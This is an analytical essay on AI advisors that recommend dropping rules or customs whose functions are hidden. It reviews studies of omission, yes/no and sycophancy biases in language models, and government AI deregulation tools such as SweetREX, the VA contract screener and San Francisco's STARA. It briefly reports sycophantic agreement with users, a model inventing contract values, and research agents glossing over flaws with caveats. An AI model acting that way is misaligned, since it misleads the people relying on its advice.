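The paper concerns a machine that pursues one goal as far as possible, which a chatbot answering a single question does not do. It applies better when an organization asks an AI advisor for savings every quarter, because each round targets whatever still prevents further savings. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper with other work on limiting how hard a system optimizes.

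People can also change the goal as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an efficient machine will make things better if people keep resetting its goal to whichever outcomes currently have the highest sensitivity. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and almost any change is too fast when a harm takes ten years to appear.

A more basic objection is that language models know a lot about what people value, so they may consider outcomes that their instructions leave out. A manager who asks only about cost may still get a warning about safety. This is an advantage over the machine in the theorem, but it helps less with hidden functions, where the missing knowledge is about cause and effect. A doctor in 1900 knew that people value their health, but did not know that lime in maize dough protected it. An advisor with the same knowledge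 would have recommended dropping the lime even while trying to protect people's health.

### What people write down

The burdens of a norm tend to be better documented than its benefits. If a second nurse has to check certain doses, the extra minutes show up in rosters, time studies and complaints, but an overdose that never happened produces no incident report. If the check also helps in a way nobody has noticed, perhaps by making the first nurse more careful, there is no record of that benefit.

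Language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in the text they learn from (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*). An efficiency argument against a procedure follows a very common pattern. A model that read everything the Fijian women had to say about their food taboos would learn the rules but no good reason for them.

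The record is also thinner for some places than for others. In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, Jill Walker Rettberg (2024), who lives in Bergen, recounts searching in Norwegian for instructions on installing a dryer. Most of the results were for gas dryers, which Norwegians do not use, and the rest were for electrical setups that do not exist in Norway. She concluded that they were machine translations of foreign pages. They read like local advice, but she had to go to a neighborhood shop for help. She could tell at once that the instructions were wrong, whereas someone who gets foreign advice about a family custom has no such quick way to check it.

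Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which AI models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of people elsewhere. An advisor with that tendency could easily underrate what a non-Western community would lose by removing a norm.

The person asking also filters what the advisor learns. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) note that people now take everyday moral questions to systems that judge a dilemma as presented and cannot probe for missing context. A manager tired of a sign-off will describe the delays it causes. An advisor with access to the company's files can look further, but the files lack the same context.

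It is unclear how much this distorts advice in practice, because the argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Some of the written record favors keeping norms, since people have written a great deal in defense of tradition and software engineers often cite Chesterton's fence. For famous cases the record is better than local knowledge. Any current model can explain why treating maize with lime matters, which most cooks never could. The worry applies mainly to norms that are local, recent or too dull for anyone to have studied. The costs of a norm can also go unrecorded. The daughters whose clan keeps them at home may have had no chance to write down what the rule did to them, and an advisor that relies on the clan's own account will make the rule look better than it is.

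### Feedback that arrives late

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They are writing about AI research, but advising on norms involves both kinds of task. Anyone can verify within a month that dropping a sign-off saved 40 hours, but finding out whether the sign-off did something nobody knew about is open-ended and may take years.

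Developers improve a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which works best when they can score each attempt quickly. They also compare models on benchmarks, which have to consist of tasks that a program can check. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, observe that "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". A benchmark for finding savings is much easier to build than one for noticing that a saving will make people ill years later. If developers train on what they can score, advisors will probably improve faster at finding savings than at judging the harm those savings will cause.

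Limited evidence suggests that AI agents can propose good ideas but test them badly. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team led by Peter Kirgis and Sayash Kapoor gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers behind those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. When the agents reviewed their own work and found problems, they mostly added caveats and carried on. An advisor that investigated a norm in this way might think of the right hidden function, test it badly and report that the norm had none.

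Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. Late feedback is also a problem for human advisors, as Bali showed. An AI system that could search decades of medical records might find a slow harm sooner than a ministry would.

Kapoor and colleagues call institutions "an important source of stability" that also needs serious reform, and they object to people who treat existing arrangements as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They also expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. A slow pace gives some protection against bad advice, because an organization that takes three years to act on a recommendation has three years to hear objections, but it delays good reforms by just as long.

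### Models often recommend doing nothing

In the best-known tests of their moral advice, AI advisors tended not to recommend removing things, contrary to what all of this suggests. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies, three of which compared models with people.

In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) responded to 22 situations. In nine, a person's own interest conflicted with the group's, and the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work. On these, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule, and even when acting might have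 helped more people. Psychologists call this omission bias. For example, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a controversial practice that would benefit public health, on which the models were more likely than people to recommend the status quo.

The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The omission bias appeared again, and most models also showed a bias toward answering "no", so their advice flipped when the question was reversed. People's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate.

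The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. So the caution probably comes from the way developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot, and different training could weaken or reverse it.

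Keeping a norm usually means doing nothing, so these models should, if anything, recommend keeping too many norms. That is good evidence against the idea that chatbots are inherently prone to recommending reckless reforms. It is weaker evidence about norms with hidden functions, since none of the dilemmas seems to have involved a rule that nobody could explain. Cheung and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone follows the advice.

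### The wording decides what inaction means

*CogBias* (2026) separates omission bias from status quo bias, which is a preference for the current state of affairs. The two usually favor the same choice, but they conflict when a rule has an expiry date, because doing nothing then ends the rule. The table shows which way each bias that Cheung and colleagues found would push an advisor.

| Question to the advisor | Bias toward inaction | Bias toward "no" |
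|---|---|---|
| Should we drop this rule? | Keep | Keep |
| Should we keep this rule? | Keep | Drop |
| This rule expires in June. Should we renew it? | Drop | Drop |
| This rule expires in June. Should we let it expire? | Drop | Keep |

If an agency gives all its rules an expiry date and then asks a cautious model which ones to renew, the model would recommend removal, even though nothing else about the rules has changed.

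In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models with pairs of scenarios in which the same answer leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times when asked whether the driver should speak leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so its answers reflect a preference for not intervening rather than a view about whether the deer should be killed. The benchmark has 218 such pairs, chosen because models playing five kinds of moral philosopher disagreed about them.

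On average, eight models chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma 30% of the time, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma models. In each of three model families, the larger model did this less often, and in the Llama family the rate fell from 49% to 11%. Five more models were tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18%), Grok 4.3 (12%) and GPT-4o (6%). These rates come from deliberately difficult dilemmas. On random samples from the whole pool of dilemmas, the averages were 17% for the original eight models and 7.5% for the other five.

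Some models had the opposite problem and intervened in both versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 23% of the time and Grok 4.3 15% of the time, and each chose inaction in both versions less often than that. GPT-4o also intervened in both slightly more often than it chose inaction in both, although Cheung and colleagues had found that it strongly preferred inaction. The two teams used different dilemmas, so their results do not contradict each other, but the results make it hard to say that chatbots in general are cautious.

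Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of prompting the original eight models. Asking a model to think step by step cut double inaction from 30% to 14%, but raised double intervention from 6% to 14%. Asking it to state a moral principle first had a similar but smaller effect. The other two prompts, which sound like good advice for anyone reviewing a norm, increased double inaction. It rose to 40% when a model had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 57% when a model had to imagine the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer early then rationalizes it.

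If this pattern carries over to advice about norms, an advisor that reasons before it answers will be less inclined to leave norms alone by reflex. It should then recommend keeping fewer norms that ought to be removed, but norms that nobody can defend will also lose some of the protection that the reflex gave them by accident.

### Newer models and the pull toward "yes"

Not every model is biased toward "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found the bias in an earlier generation of models, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) broke the bias into components in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

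A model may answer "yes" because of a bias toward the word itself, toward the option listed first, or toward affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately, in part by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and scored each bias from −1 to +1. On the ordinary yes/no test, where a model that always answered "no" would score −1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. Almost all of that bias came from the word and its position on the page.

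Several newer models showed little bias on the ordinary test but were biased toward affirming the proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, but its bias toward affirming was +0.42 with reasoning turned off and still +0.22 at the highest reasoning effort Huang tested. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. Others did much better, and Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of any kind.

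A manager who asks such a model "Should we drop the second check?" gives it a proposal to affirm. Huang found that these biases matter most when a model is nearly undecided and vanish when it strongly favors one answer. A model could well be nearly undecided about a norm with modest drawbacks and no known benefit, so the wording of the question might determine what it recommends.

The manager's own opinion can influence the answer too. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) that AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that the human ratings used to train them favored answers that agreed with the user. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses the term "directional blindness" for moral judgments that give way to pressure whether the pressure is right or wrong. People who consult an advisor about a rule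 are often already tired of it. Agreeing with them probably leads models to recommend removal more often than any general bias toward reform does, though the same tendency would equally lead an advisor to reassure a traditionalist that a harmful custom should stay.

### Taboos that seem harmless

Psychologists commonly study norms that people defend without reasons by describing an act that breaks a taboo but harms no one, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Many people insist that the act is wrong even after they run out of arguments, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* put such scenarios to GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 to examine how the models judge these acts and what constrains the models' behavior.

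This case is closer to the problem of unexplained norms than a dilemma about a deer is, because the people defending the taboo can't explain it, like a villager who can only answer that it is the custom. But the experimenters stipulate that the act is harmless, whereas an advisor would need to find out whether a real taboo prevents some harm. A model that condemns the act might be protecting useful norms or just rejecting whatever seems disgusting, while one that permits it might be reasoning well from the stated facts and might still be careful with a real taboo whose effects nobody has studied.

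The essay *Token and taboo* points out that developers train models to be harmless relative to current norms, but that people have often had to question a taboo to recognize a moral crime. Its example is the taboo in America in 1850 against saying that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. A model trained this way may be far too protective of the norms its developers share, while treating the unfamiliar customs of a fishing village as open to question.

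### One advisor for many communities

Suppose 100 communities share a norm that protects children from disease, though nobody knows it does. Each community asks an AI advisor whether to drop the norm and follows the advice. Each advisor has a 20% chance of wrongly recommending removal. If the advisors make their mistakes independently, about 20 communities drop the norm and 80 keep it. Some years later, people can notice that children are sick more often in the communities that dropped it.

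If all 100 communities consult the same system and it gives them all the same answer, there is an 80% chance that they all keep the norm and a 20% chance that they all drop it. The average number of wrongful removals is still 20. But if they all drop it, no community that kept the norm is left for comparison, and the illness looks unavoidable.

If every group drops a norm on the same advisor's recommendation, nobody is left to relearn it from. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks and regained them only because people on Baffin Island still made them. A shared advisor can remove such differences between groups faster than neighbors who copy one another. A government can do it faster still by running one tool over the rules of many agencies, as US officials set out to do with SweetREX, a system for finding regulations to repeal.

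Real advice is less uniform than in this example because a model's answer depends on how each community words its question. This sensitivity to wording makes the advice unreliable, but it also preserves some variety. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift a model's judgments. The variety shrinks when everyone uses the same template for their questions, as the branches of one company or the offices of one ministry probably would.

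Consulting a rival company's model may not help much. Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was on graded scales, and found that models from all three companies ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar orders. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception. It ranked them differently, and its order stayed stable however he asked the questions. Models that agree about moral dilemmas may not make the same mistakes about fishing customs, but their agreement is a reason not to treat the same answer from three chatbots as three independent opinions.

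The effect could also build up over time. Dentella and colleagues expect people to pass on knowledge partly on the basis of text that models produce. If an advisor calls a norm pointless and thousands of people repeat this in reports and posts, a later model will have plenty of text supporting that claim to draw on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that culture has until now needed people to carry it, so practices that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with them or lose followers. As AI systems write, recommend and pass on more of what people read, that check weakens, and practices can spread because they suit the AI systems or the institutions that run them. On this view, bad advice about norms would be one part of a slow loss of human influence that could happen without a hostile AI or a single disastrous decision.

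People with capable and loyal AI advisors could ask for warnings about this drift towards removing norms, and then act on those warnings. A good advisor might save hidden functions that people would otherwise lose through migration, fashion or commercial pressure, and it could help spread the abandonment of cruel customs as quickly as that of useful ones. But it cannot warn anyone about a function it has not identified. If someone keeps count, it could still report that it has given the same advice to a great many communities.

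## What governments asked AI tools to remove, and on what terms

US officials have used AI tools to find federal regulations, hospital contracts, city reporting duties and state rules that they could remove. These are all written down, and most have recorded reasons. A federal agency publishes an explanation when it issues a regulation, a city board holds hearings before it passes an ordinance, and a contract describes the work it pays for. A contract isn't a norm, but an official deciding whether to cancel one also has to find out what it does. These programs can therefore show whether anyone looked for a function that they could have found, but they reveal little about functions that nobody has ever known, like that of the Fijian food taboos.

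Whether a useful rule survives a program depends partly on what officials ask the tool, what text they give it, what happens to a rule when nobody objects, who has to justify a decision, and what people can restore afterward.

### SweetREX at the US housing department

In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, presented an AI tool called SweetREX to staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool would analyze all of HUD's regulations and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. The regulations include rules on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance and legal aid for people facing foreclosure. The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the presentation and a guide for reviewers through freedom-of-information requests, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation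 extermination’ tool to HUD*. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that DOGE built SweetREX on Google's Gemini model.

Under the reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, staff would work through a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. The tool would fill in a column headed "Statutorily Required" with yes or no, and the reviewer would agree, disagree or exclude the section. If the tool's answer was no and the reviewer agreed, the section would be removed, and the reviewer would only have to name a contact and suggest a type of rulemaking. If the reviewer disagreed, the section would stay, but the reviewer would have to consider deleting parts of it.

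DOGE told reviewers that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". To keep a section the tool had marked for deletion, a reviewer had to write roughly three or four sentences, ideally explaining why the section was essential to the agency's core mission, to a statute or to the integrity of a program. Deleting a section the tool had marked as required took only about one sentence, and agreeing with a proposed deletion took no explanation. The same lengths applied to individual clauses.

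An official with 100 sections marked for deletion could therefore accept every deletion without writing anything, but would have to write 300 to 400 sentences to keep them all. Writing those sentences may help by making the official think about what a section is for, but the guide required the least of this thinking when the official chose to delete. An official who suspected that a section did something useful, but couldn't say what, had no good answer. The option to exclude a section was mainly for procedural obstacles, such as a separate rulemaking already under way.

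The guide lists nine criteria for marking a regulation. Four concern legal authority: the regulation lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute, raises constitutional concerns, rests on an unlawful delegation of power by Congress, or settles a major issue without clear authorization. Three concern burdens: its costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, it impedes innovation or economic development, or it burdens small businesses and private enterprise too heavily. The last two cover regulations that merely repeat a statute and those that classify people by race. DOGE derived the criteria from an executive order and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts must decide for themselves whether an agency acted within its statutory authority.

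Only the criterion on private costs mentions benefits to the public. The question in the spreadsheet was whether a statute requires a section, and a section can be useful without being required. Suppose a statute requires an agency to prevent fraud in a loan program, and the agency adds a ten-day waiting period after a surge in fraud. Someone comparing the regulation with the statute would find no requirement for a ten-day wait. The reason for it would be in the explanation the agency published at the time.

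There is a reasonable case for SweetREX. According to the presentation, staff had "full control of which regulations stay or go", and attorneys would review the results before public comment. An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, so a regulation that exceeds them is unlawful even if it does some good, and Congress can still enact it as law. Unnecessary rules are also expensive. HUD argued in 2026 that regulation adds almost $94,000 to the price of a newly built single-family house. And an agency that keeps every section until somebody makes a case against it may never review most of them. DOGE claimed that the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%.

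Some of those savings would come from the public comment stage, when outsiders can point out a function that staff missed. DOGE estimated that legal and policy teams need about 36 hours to deal with 100,000 comments, and that SweetREX would reduce this to 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the estimate was "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules that the department wanted out quickly. SweetREX would group comments that make similar arguments, and staff would select the arguments to use in the final rule. In that process, staff could easily miss a comment from the only person who remembers why a clause exists.

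The guide also offers a faster route, a direct final rule, for deletions that are unlikely to draw significant adverse comment, such as "removal of clearly obsolete provisions". That makes sense for a newspaper-rack rule in a city without newspaper racks. But a rule whose function nobody knows is also unlikely to draw objections, so it would tend to take the route with the least scrutiny.

The tool also made legal mistakes. Ho and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* report in which a HUD employee described a couple of places where the AI had misread a regulation and judged its language to be outside the statute, when the language was correct.

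Nobody has traced the removal of a HUD rule to SweetREX. In May 2026 a person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD's inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool, and HUD's press office did not answer questions about it. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI to choose regulations to change. The guide is therefore good evidence of the terms DOGE proposed, but it is not evidence that the tool caused harm.

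If HUD deleted a useful section, its text would survive in the public record, but HUD would normally need a new rulemaking to bring it back. In the presentation, agencies were also promised help meeting a "10:1 cut ratio" of rules removed to rules added. A restored rule might count as an addition, and HUD would then have to remove ten others.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

An executive order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had about 76,000 contracts. DOGE assigned the work to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and had a first version of an AI tool on his second day, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts the tool flagged.

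The tool used a language model to go over each contract twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for something the department could cancel. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

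The model invented many of the contract values. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

The test of whether a contract was "directly supporting patient care" did more damage, because a better model would not necessarily have fixed it. Hospitals depend on a lot of work that supports care indirectly, and the test excluded all of it. The model flagged an internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It flagged another contract while describing the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". The model had described that contract's function correctly, but the function didn't count under the test.

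In one case the model failed to extract any information and filled every field with "not found". It still flagged the contract, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its text describes the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model treated its own lack of information as a sign that the contract was unnecessary, even though the document under review gave the reason for it. People make the same mistake when they decide that a custom is useless because nobody has explained it.

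ProPublica found that every clarification Lavingia and his colleagues had added to the tool's instructions in response to errors dealt with cases where it had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one passage probably came from a session where somebody at DOGE complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. If people correct a tool only when it wrongly keeps something, it will drift toward wrongly removing things, even when each correction is sensible.

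The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments and one for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Other people made the final decisions, and the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, so the tool may not have caused these cancellations.

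Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He acknowledged mistakes, blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools, and said that nobody canceled a contract without human review. The VA called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Its spokesman said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

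The protection this review gave depends on how much time and space reviewers had to defend a contract. VA employees told ProPublica that early in 2025, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes got little time to do so, and one recalled having a few hours. An internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters, about 40 words. It is unclear whether that limit also applied to contracts the tool flagged. Many employees could not see who made the final decisions.

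Outsiders had trouble getting mistakes reversed because the VA would not tell them what it had canceled, even when members of Congress asked for specifics. Lavingia published a version of his code, which let contractors see how DOGE was judging them. A current model could read each contract in full and would probably get far more of the values right. But if officials told it to spare only direct patient care, it could still follow that instruction and flag the internet service.

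### San Francisco and STARA

San Francisco's City Attorney's office gave its tool an easier task, which was to find the provisions in the city's codes and resolutions that require a department to write a report. These texts contain nearly 16 million words. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab supplied the tool, STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), which lists provisions that fit a description but does not judge whether the city needs them.

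*What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes how STARA works. It first splits a legal code into chunks of about 1,000 words and attaches the context a reader would need: where the chunk sits in the code, the definitions that apply to it, and the opening words of any sentence that runs across several numbered clauses. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code, for instance, defines terms for all of Chapter 41, so STARA attaches those definitions wherever the terms appear in that chapter. The user then describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into a multi-step test. A broad keyword filter reduces the code to a few thousand candidates, and the model applies the test to each.

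People can check a list like this against lists made by hand. When the city wanted to count its commissions, STARA found all 113 that the attorneys had documented and more than 30 others. In federal law, it found 514 criminal statutes missing from the most comprehensive earlier survey. There is no comparable list for checking whether a rule is unnecessary.

STARA found 528 required reports. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, could amend 488 of them by ordinance. City attorneys then asked every department responsible for one of these reports whether it still produced the report, whether the original purpose still held, and whether dropping the report would have unintended consequences. In June 2025 the City Attorney proposed deleting 140 reports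 and modifying or merging 34, together 36% of the 488.

The consultation revealed functions that nobody could have found by reading the code. Ho and colleagues, who include the RegLab team that worked with the city, write that some departments discovered duties they had not known about, while others identified requirements that looked obsolete but still served important oversight functions. The project took about two months from conception to proposed legislation, so looking for functions did not make it impractical.

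One weakness of the project was that the attorneys mainly asked the people who write the reports, who know how much work a report takes but may not know who uses it. Planning was partly an exception, since the Planning Commission held a public hearing on the changes that affected it. Ho and colleagues report "universal enthusiasm" for the project in the departments, as one would expect from staff who would have less paperwork.

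There was good evidence that many reports did nothing. The Planning Department found that it failed to produce about half its recurring reports, and it knew of no complaints. Its April 2023 report on the city's housing balance overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40%, and apparently nobody noticed. Public Works still had to report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. Rafael Mandelman, the board president and sponsor of the ordinance, pointed out that staff who skip even a pointless report are technically breaking the law.

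A report that nobody reads could still have an effect. A department has to collect the data to write it, and officials who expect an audit may behave better even if nobody reads it. The city's consultation would reveal such effects only if someone in the department had noticed them.

#### The ordinance and its amendments

By June 2026 the proposal had become a 362-page ordinance. Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, told a committee that the official summary omitted some changes and that she and a staff member had trouble working out what some passages did. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to understand the ordinance, according to Mission Local's *S.F. supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* (2026). Melgar supported most of the changes but thought some deserved more scrutiny, and asked whether the city should still track equal pay for women. The board postponed the vote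 by two weeks.

The postponement gave the supervisors time to save several reports, and on July 14 they voted 11–0 to amend the ordinance. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that they restored twice-yearly reports on sexual harassment complaints, a report every two years on the representation of women on city property, and figures on small businesses that win city contracts. They also restored a requirement that the police and the district attorney share domestic violence data with the Department on the Status of Women (Mission Local, 2026). These reports had identifiable users outside the department that wrote them. The first round of consultation had missed these reports, but two more weeks of argument were enough to identify them.

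The equal pay report was a different problem. According to the minutes, the board took that section out of the ordinance because an earlier ordinance had already abolished the reporting requirement. A supervisor had used a chatbot to help her find the question of whether the city should still produce the report, when the city's own code no longer required it.

The amended ordinance passed 7 to 4, and the board gave it final approval on July 21. Sources differ on how many reports it removed. Ho and colleagues give 174 deleted or merged in the enacted version, the same as in the original proposal, although the board had restored several in between. The San Francisco Public Press' *City Hall Debate* puts the number eliminated at about 140.

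The main remaining dispute was about surveillance. The ordinance changed the city's audit of its surveillance technology from every year to every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder, who voted no, argued that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. Suppose a department starts misusing a camera system at a random point between two audits. The next audit is six months away on average under the annual schedule, and two and a half years away under the five-year schedule. The city avoids four out of five audits but accepts the longer delay. That may be reasonable if the audits have found little, but it is a policy decision, and a supervisor could easily miss it in an ordinance that also abolishes reports on newspaper racks.

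Supervisor Shamann Walton objected that everyone except the public had been able to comment, and wanted the board to split the ordinance into smaller ones. Ho and colleagues reply that the attorneys and departments had examined each provision separately before anyone combined them, and that the piecemeal method had failed for decades. A 2023 ordinance written to reduce reporting abolished two reports and created a new one. The board's rules call for expiry dates on most advisory bodies, but a civil grand jury found in 2024 that about three-quarters of them had none.

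The supervisors can restore a deleted report with another ordinance, and Melgar said before the vote that she would look into follow-up legislation. But if a department has stopped recording the figures, the restored report will have a permanent gap for those years.

### Virginia and Ohio

Virginia has the best-known state program. Governor Glenn Youngkin created an Office of Regulatory Management in 2022 and told it to cut regulatory requirements by 25%. For three years, coordinators at 66 agencies reviewed the state's rules, mostly by hand. By the office's own figures, agencies streamlined about 35% of regulations and cut more than 49% of the text of their guidance documents, saving an estimated $1.4 billion a year. Near the end of this period, the state hired Vulcan Technologies, a startup about a month old, to run an AI pilot.

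Reeve Bull, who directed the office, has defended the program, and a paper he wrote with Patrick McLaughlin, quoted by Ho and colleagues, calls Virginia's successes "a model that would-be reformers can emulate". Ho and colleagues think that reformers who copy it by starting with AI will be disappointed. The manual review had essentially reached the target before the AI arrived, and the pilot depended on agency staff who checked the AI's output and supplied what it lacked. Vulcan has not published its method for classifying rules, and nobody independent has audited it. Ho and colleagues have an interest in this argument because they built their own tool, but the dates support their argument, since most of Virginia's savings came from agency staff working toward a target over three years.

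Large numbers of deletions can also be less significant than they sound. Ohio used RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte, in a program that rescinded about 930 rules. By Ho and colleagues' count, 517 of these governed instant lottery games that Ohio no longer ran, and 179 were duplicate rules on horse racing. Together, these made up three-quarters of the total. Rules for a discontinued lottery game are very unlikely to have a hidden function. The Lottery Commission had helped identify its own obsolete rules, so AI probably wasn't needed to find them.

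### What happens when nobody speaks up

The table compares the three programs whose terms are public in some detail.

| | SweetREX | Veterans Affairs tool | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question to the tool | Does a statute require this section? | Does this contract directly support patient care? | Does this provision require a report? |
| What the tool received | Regulations and statutes | The first 10,000 characters of each contract | The city's codes and resolutions, with definitions attached |
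| If nobody objects | The section goes | The contract stays on the list of candidates for cancellation | The report stays, until a deletion enters the ordinance |
| Who has to justify what | Staff, in three or four sentences to keep and about one to delete | Staff who want to keep a contract, in 255 characters under an earlier process | Departments that propose a deletion, then the board by public vote |
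| How to restore it | A new rulemaking | A new contract | Another ordinance, but with gaps in the data |

San Francisco's default changed partway through the process. While attorneys were consulting departments, a report stayed unless somebody proposed to drop it. Once a deletion was in the ordinance, it would take effect unless a supervisor noticed it among 362 pages. The clerk's complaint was about this second stage. A board that votes on one large package has the same default as a SweetREX reviewer, though people had already checked the proposals given to the supervisors.

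The default for unexamined sections matters most when reviewers are short of time. Suppose an official can examine only 40 of 100 sections before the deadline. Ten of the 100 are useful, spread evenly, and the official decides correctly about every section he examines. Deleting the other 60 by default would remove six useful sections and 54 useless ones, while the opposite default would keep all 60. Deleting by default is the worse policy only if losing a useful section does more than nine times as much harm as keeping a useless one. That could be true of rules on building safety and is surely false of rules on newspaper racks, so a single default for all of an agency's rules will be wrong for some of them.

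More time reduces both kinds of error, whichever default applies. The VA's reviewers worked under a 30-day order. San Francisco's supervisors had a year and were still finding reports worth keeping in the last two weeks.

None of the main questions in the table is about why somebody wrote the rule. San Francisco's attorneys did look into that, but by asking people rather than using a language model. A model that can search 16 million words for reporting duties could also search hearing transcripts, old minutes and the *Federal Register* for the reasons behind those duties, and give them to the reviewer with the proposed deletion.

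## Estimating the chance that a norm has a hidden function

An official can search old minutes and hearing transcripts for the reason behind a written rule, but most customs have no such records. Someone whose AI advisor recommends dropping a custom usually knows only that people have followed it for a long time and that nobody can explain its purpose. The first step is to use those two facts, and whatever else is easy to find out, to estimate roughly how likely the custom is to have a hidden function.

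### How much survival proves

Suppose a community starts with 100 rules, of which 20 do some good and 80 do nothing. A century later, 18 of the useful rules are still in force. If the community rarely gets rid of useless rules, 64 of the 80 might also remain. A surviving rule then has an 18 in 82 chance of being useful, or 22%, which is hardly better than the original 20%. If the community instead gets rid of most of them and only 8 useless rules remain, the chance is 18 in 26, or 69%.

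Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the norm has a function ÷ chance of the evidence if it has none)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Useful rules have a 90% chance of surviving. If useless rules have an 80% chance, the ratio is 1.125 and the odds become 1.125 to 4. If useless rules have a 10% chance, the ratio is 9 and the odds become 9 to 4. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a / (a + b), so the results are again 22% and 69%.

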